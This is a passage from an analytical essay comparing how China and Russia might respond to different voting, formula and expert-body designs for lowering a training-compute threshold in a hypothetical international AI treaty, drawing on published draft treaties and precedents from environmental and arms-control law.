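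This reply is stronger than the original argument, but it relies on cases chosen for their outcome. China changed at least some of its measures after most WTO rulings against it and followed the ship efficiency standards it had voted against. Russia accepted the listing of Novichok agents. Complying with these decisions required smaller sacrifices, which supports the critic, but the decisions left less room for legal argument. When China and Russia refused a result, they could claim that arbitrators had ruled on sovereignty, that judges had stretched a convention, or that European governments had skipped a required step. A vote that only changed a number within a permitted range would give them fewer grounds for legal objections.

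A government determined to refuse a change would still find grounds in the broad limits that Chinese and Russian law place on carrying out treaties. So the critic's cases show that either country might join and later refuse a change, not that it must refuse to join. The main risk would then come at the first vote that would place a heavy burden on one of them, perhaps years after signature.

### Doctrine or interest

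If a state's consent gives way when it becomes too burdensome, perhaps interests decide what the state does and doctrine only justifies it. In *Sovereignty*, the American political scientist Krasner calls the general pattern "organized hypocrisy", meaning longstanding norms that governments frequently violate. He argues that rulers have mostly wanted to stay in power, not to uphold international principles. The chapter *The durability of organized hypocrisy* (2011) separates a logic of appropriateness, which concerns how a sovereign state is supposed to behave, from logics of consequences, which often lead it to act differently.

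On this account, governments break the norm of sovereignty while continuing to affirm it. China or Russia might therefore accept a body that intruded on its sovereignty if the treaty declared that it did not. The other parties would give up very little by agreeing to a sovereignty article like the one in the cybercrime convention.

The American legal scholar Tom Ginsburg looks instead at the type of government. In *Authoritarian International Law?* (2020), he argues that authoritarian governments put more weight than democracies do on looser cooperation, negotiated settlements and rules that help the regime survive. Hurd (2020) replied that Ginsburg's article shows both kinds of government using law to pursue their goals.

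Graham Allison's explanation is power. In *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers* (2016), reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, he quoted Jeane Kirkpatrick, an American ambassador to the UN, who described the International Court of Justice as a body "which nations sometimes accept and sometimes don't". His claim that permanent members never accept rulings against their vital interests is hard to refute, because it covers only rulings that the state itself thought harmful to its sovereignty or security. If a state complied, he could answer that it had not minded the ruling much. The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?* objected that he made China's refusal look normal, and pointed out that major powers had sometimes rejected a verdict and complied anyway.

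These explanations predict different reactions to a vote on lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. If China and Russia act on doctrine, they will object to majority voting while they negotiate the treaty, even if they expect to win most votes. If they act on their interests, they will object when they lose a vote. China might even support the lower threshold, because the limit could stop American companies first if they are ahead, as Finke assumes.

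If Ginsburg is right, the threshold may worry Beijing and Moscow less than the openness that comes with it. Scher and colleagues propose voiding confidentiality agreements that prevent employees from reporting violations, and having parties offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Both governments would probably find these terms harder to accept than a lower threshold. If Allison is right, the United States would be no more reliable than China, and neither should expect the other to obey a decision that hurts its own interests.

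China and Russia both asked for fresh consent under the Stockholm Convention, where the stakes were low, which suggests that they care about the procedure itself. But both have accepted much stronger procedures when membership was valuable or the subject was narrow. It seems that interests mostly decide which results each government obeys, while doctrine affects which clauses it asks for and how it defends a refusal.

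### Two published drafts

Two draft treaties, neither written by a government, include specific wording for the power to change a threshold. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24, which already makes it much stricter than the hypothetical treaty. Its Executive Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the agreement's technical body. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of the United States and China.

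The Director-General, who heads the technical body, may change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days and then needs the Council's approval. It is unclear from the wording whether one Council member could veto it earlier. Amendments take effect as soon as the Council agrees on them, and the other parties may only make recommendations.

The other text is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. Each permanent member of the Security Council would have a seat, the other parties would elect ten members, and each member would have one vote. If the council didn't reach consensus within 24 hours, it would decide by a majority of those present and voting. Eight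 votes could lower the threshold if all members voted, and six could be enough if only ten members, the quorum, attended.

China and Russia would therefore have permanent seats but no veto. The drafters, who admit they are not well versed in international law, explain the seats by analogy with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its five recognised nuclear powers are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the drafters think the treaty would have failed without them. The NPT also lets each of those five block an amendment, but the drafters did not copy this protection.

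### The threshold vote under six designs

Suppose that China or Russia votes against lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in the hypothetical vote, and that the company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations is in its territory. The tables show how six designs would work in each case. The last column is all inference, as is much of the column on doctrine, because no AI treaty of this kind exists.

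**If China opposes the change**

| Design | Doctrine | Domestic law | Closest precedent | Where it would probably break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified amendment | Fully compatible | The Standing Committee ratifies each change | The ozone treaty's amendment on HFCs | China delays and stays at 10^26 |
| Tacit acceptance with an opt-out | Compatible, since China can object | Unclear whether each change goes back to the Standing Committee | Stockholm Convention | China opts out, and its rivals follow |
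| Consensus of the parties | Compatible | Same uncertainty | The 2007 cut in HCFCs | China blocks the change or asks for payment |
| Two-thirds vote, veto for leading AI states | Protects China, but sits badly with its objection to governance by a few states | The Standing Committee approves the power on joining | Security Council | Deadlock with the United States |
| Two-thirds vote, no veto | Arguable, if the mandate is narrow | Same, but officials could invoke national security against a change | Ship efficiency standards of 2011 | China loses a costly vote and disobeys, perhaps secretly |
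| Expert body or fixed formula | A formula is easier to accept than experts with discretion | The Standing Committee approves either on joining | Scheduled cuts in HCFCs | China disputes the experts' neutrality |

**If Russia opposes the change**

| Design | Doctrine | Domestic law | Closest precedent | Where it would probably break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified amendment | Fully compatible | A new federal law for each change of this kind | The ozone treaty's amendment on HFCs | Russia does not ratify |
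| Tacit acceptance with an opt-out | Compatible, since Russia can object | One federal law on joining | Stockholm Convention | Russia objects, or its Constitutional Court blocks the change after the deadline |
| Consensus of the parties | Russia's preferred procedure | One federal law, with possible court review | The Novichok listing | Russia blocks the change or trades its agreement for a concession |
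| Two-thirds vote, veto for leading AI states | Unacceptable on security matters unless Russia has a veto | One federal law, with possible court review | Security Council, if Russia has a veto | Russia stays out, or uses its veto to protect a partner |
| Two-thirds vote, no veto | "Supra-national" in the usual sense | One federal law, with possible court review | The 2018 vote on chemical weapons | Russia refuses to join, or denies that the conference had the power |
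| Expert body or fixed formula | A formula is easier to accept than experts with discretion | One federal law, and a formula leaves little for the court to review later | Board of the Eurasian Economic Commission | Russia rejects the experts as biased |

### Designs that let a state refuse

Amendment by ratification is the easiest design for both governments to accept, but it is slow. Russia took four years to accept the ozone treaty's amendment on HFCs, and China took four years and eight months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. Over four years and eight months, that compounds to a factor of about 170, so a tenfold cut in the threshold would be badly out of date by the time both governments had approved it. Washington and Beijing would also probably each wait for the other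 to ratify first.

Tacit acceptance would be faster, but a short objection period might not give China's Standing Committee time to consider a change. The committee usually meets every two months, so the ten months allowed under the health regulations would be enough, but the thirty days in the draft by Scher and colleagues might not be.

An opt-out would also do more damage in an AI treaty than in shipping, where ports can apply a rule to foreign ships whose governments rejected it. If China opted out of the lower threshold, the United States would have little reason to keep to it. If the treaty let states declare on joining that no change binds them without their express acceptance, China and Russia would probably do so, as they did under the Stockholm Convention, and might then not need to opt out.

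Consensus suits Russia especially well because it lets Moscow block decisions, a power its AI industry alone would not give it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on AI chips with built-in devices that enforce agreed rules, also makes a practical case for consensus. It envisages an international body that sets how large a computer cluster can be without needing these devices. But no mechanism could stop a country that makes its own chips from leaving the devices out, so states would have to keep renegotiating the limits and reach some form of consensus. China makes its own AI chips, so outvoting it might achieve little.

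The weakness of consensus is that the old threshold remains when the parties fail to agree. Regular meetings help only a little, because one party could object every time. Under Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). If such a review needed consensus, a single party could block any change year after year.

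### Votes with and without a veto

If the leading AI states each had a veto, China could block the cut in the threshold to 10^25, so it could accept this design without risking an obligation it did not want. With these vetoes, the threshold would change only when Washington and Beijing both wanted it to. Defending the privilege would embarrass China, because it objects to small groups running AI governance. The embarrassment probably would not deter China, since it already has a veto in the Security Council.

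Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a veto over the rules would not protect a state from all outside control. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so an American inspector could stop a Chinese run that was otherwise legal. Beijing would have the same power over American companies, which is probably its best reason to agree.

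Russia would face the same inspectors but have no power over American or Chinese runs. The technical body would pass all the information it received to Washington and Beijing, and the Council could amend the agreement without Moscow's consent. Parties could also take "Protective Actions" against a state if there were credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The draft mentions an appeal to the Security Council as one step to try first, but does not require its approval. Russia and China would find this hard to reconcile with their joint declarations against unilateral intervention.

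Scher and colleagues recognise that permanent members of the Security Council will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests, and they leave the membership of the Executive Council open to negotiation. A seat would give Russia a veto and remove its main objection, but Russia could use that veto to protect a partner, as it did in the Security Council when it ended the UN expert panel on North Korea. The agreement could instead start without Russia, and members could later offer it access to AI infrastructure or impose sanctions, which Scher and colleagues suggest for reluctant states generally. Russia's absence would matter less than China's because Russia trains far fewer large models, but it could still veto any Security Council action to enforce the agreement.

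Under a two-thirds vote with no veto, a state that opposes a decision needs enough allies to block it. To block the 2018 decision on identifying users of chemical weapons, Russia and China would have needed 12 of its 82 supporters to vote no. The 38 members of WAICO could block a two-thirds majority by voting together whenever no more than 113 states voted. But many of the members have no large training runs to protect and might welcome a limit on other countries' models. Requiring separate majorities of developing countries and other parties, as in the ozone treaty, would give China some protection if it counted as a developing country, but would give Russia less.

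China might accept a two-thirds vote on a narrow range of numbers, because it has accepted comparable procedures for refrigerants and ships. It is much less certain to comply after losing a vote, because the company's planned run could matter to national security. Russia would more likely refuse to join, given its stated opposition to supranational oversight of AI. Both states would find the agency in the book's draft even harder to accept, because a simple majority of its council could lower the threshold and order an inspection.

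### Experts and formulas

With a fixed formula, the parties settle all later changes when they negotiate the treaty. Suppose the treaty divided the threshold by three each year, to match the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. The threshold would fall from 10^26 to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. The company could start its run of 3 × 10^25 operations without approval until the second cut.

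With a formula, each government would know every figure in advance, which is as close to fresh consent as an automatic change can come. A formula also fits Russian law unusually well. If the threshold falls automatically, no international body makes a later decision, so the Constitutional Court would probably have nothing to review once the treaty was in force.

The formula could still be wrong. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer architecture, which current language models use, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention would leave the threshold far too high. If the treaty also restricted research into better algorithms, as their draft does, progress might slow, leaving the threshold lower than necessary.

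A partial solution would be to let the threshold fall on schedule unless the parties voted to stop it. China and Russia accepted a similar rule in the snapback clause, although only for Iran. They later denied that the sanctions had returned, which suggests that the treaty should avoid complicated steps before the vote.

An expert body could respond to inventions that a formula missed, but both governments would probably distrust it. Finke expects governments to regard a council of AI safety experts as a limit on their sovereignty. The experts might worry most about rogue AI while a government worried more about unemployment, or they might be more cautious than the government. Finke also considers limiting the experts to judging whether researchers have solved problems that the governments consider central to safety. Russia would probably also want the right to appeal any expert body's decisions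 to national leaders, as in the Eurasian Economic Union, with the old threshold staying in force until the leaders decided.

### What would change these answers

A limit on how far the threshold may move would probably do the most to make a vote acceptable. For example, the treaty could allow a two-thirds majority to set any figure between 10^25 and 10^26 and require ratification for anything lower. Each government would then know the worst possible result when it joined and could plan its data centres accordingly.

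A written mandate would have a similar effect on the subjects the body may regulate. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can change the thresholds, the boundaries of restricted research and the size of chip clusters that need monitoring. The definition of "dangerous AI activities" may also change while the agreement is in force. This flexibility is useful because the technology changes quickly, but a Chinese or Russian lawyer could object to almost any decision made under such a definition on the grounds that the state had never agreed to it.

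Excluding military systems would remove Russia's firmest objection and probably ease China's concerns too. Neither draft exempts military training runs, and governments could easily abuse such an exemption. A narrower exemption might cover how armed forces use AI, while the threshold still applied to every training run. Inspectors at military sites could be limited to measuring computing power, but even this would conflict with Russia's insistence that states share information on military AI voluntarily.

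Inspection rules could matter more to both governments than the voting rule. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but it faces at most 20 such inspections a year, and the inspectors need its approval. The Council must also agree to each inspection by consensus, so China could apparently block one on its own territory, although Russia could not. American officials would probably consider this too weak. China would probably consider the draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* too strong, since a majority can order an inspection. But under Article IV of that draft, the agency would share information about a declared run only if it found a violation. Russia would probably prefer that rule to one that sends its companies' information to Washington and Beijing.

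A right to withdraw limits what a state risks by consenting in advance, but a quick exit weakens the treaty for everyone else. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that the parties could respond if an outside state was catching up. Scher and colleagues require 12 months, during which the departing state must put its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under others' control or make them permanently unusable. Even after leaving, it could face Protective Actions. These terms close an obvious loophole, but by joining, China would be agreeing that it could never leave with its AI industry intact. It might well refuse such a treaty even if it had a veto over every threshold.

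Finke also considers a fixed term, after which the parties would vote on extending the agreement. Each government would then renew or withdraw its advance consent every few years, which should make a stronger voting rule easier to accept. However, a developer that expected the treaty to lapse could spend the treaty's last year preparing for a much larger training run.

Governments' beliefs about the danger may matter more than any clause. Finke argues that states accepted nuclear inspections, an unprecedented level of international control at the time, because they strongly believed in the risk of nuclear war. China and Russia might accept a stronger AI body if they came to fear an AI system that nobody controlled more than a rival's AI project. Russia's official statements show little sign of this yet. China has expressed concern about safety in its statements but hasn't offered any specific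 power to an international body.

The stages MIRI describes for adopting the draft take this into account. In the first, the United States and China would promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin limited exchanges of information. They would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate binding limits and test ways of verifying them only after these steps. The AI incident channel that Washington announced after the September 2026 summit resembles one of the early measures.
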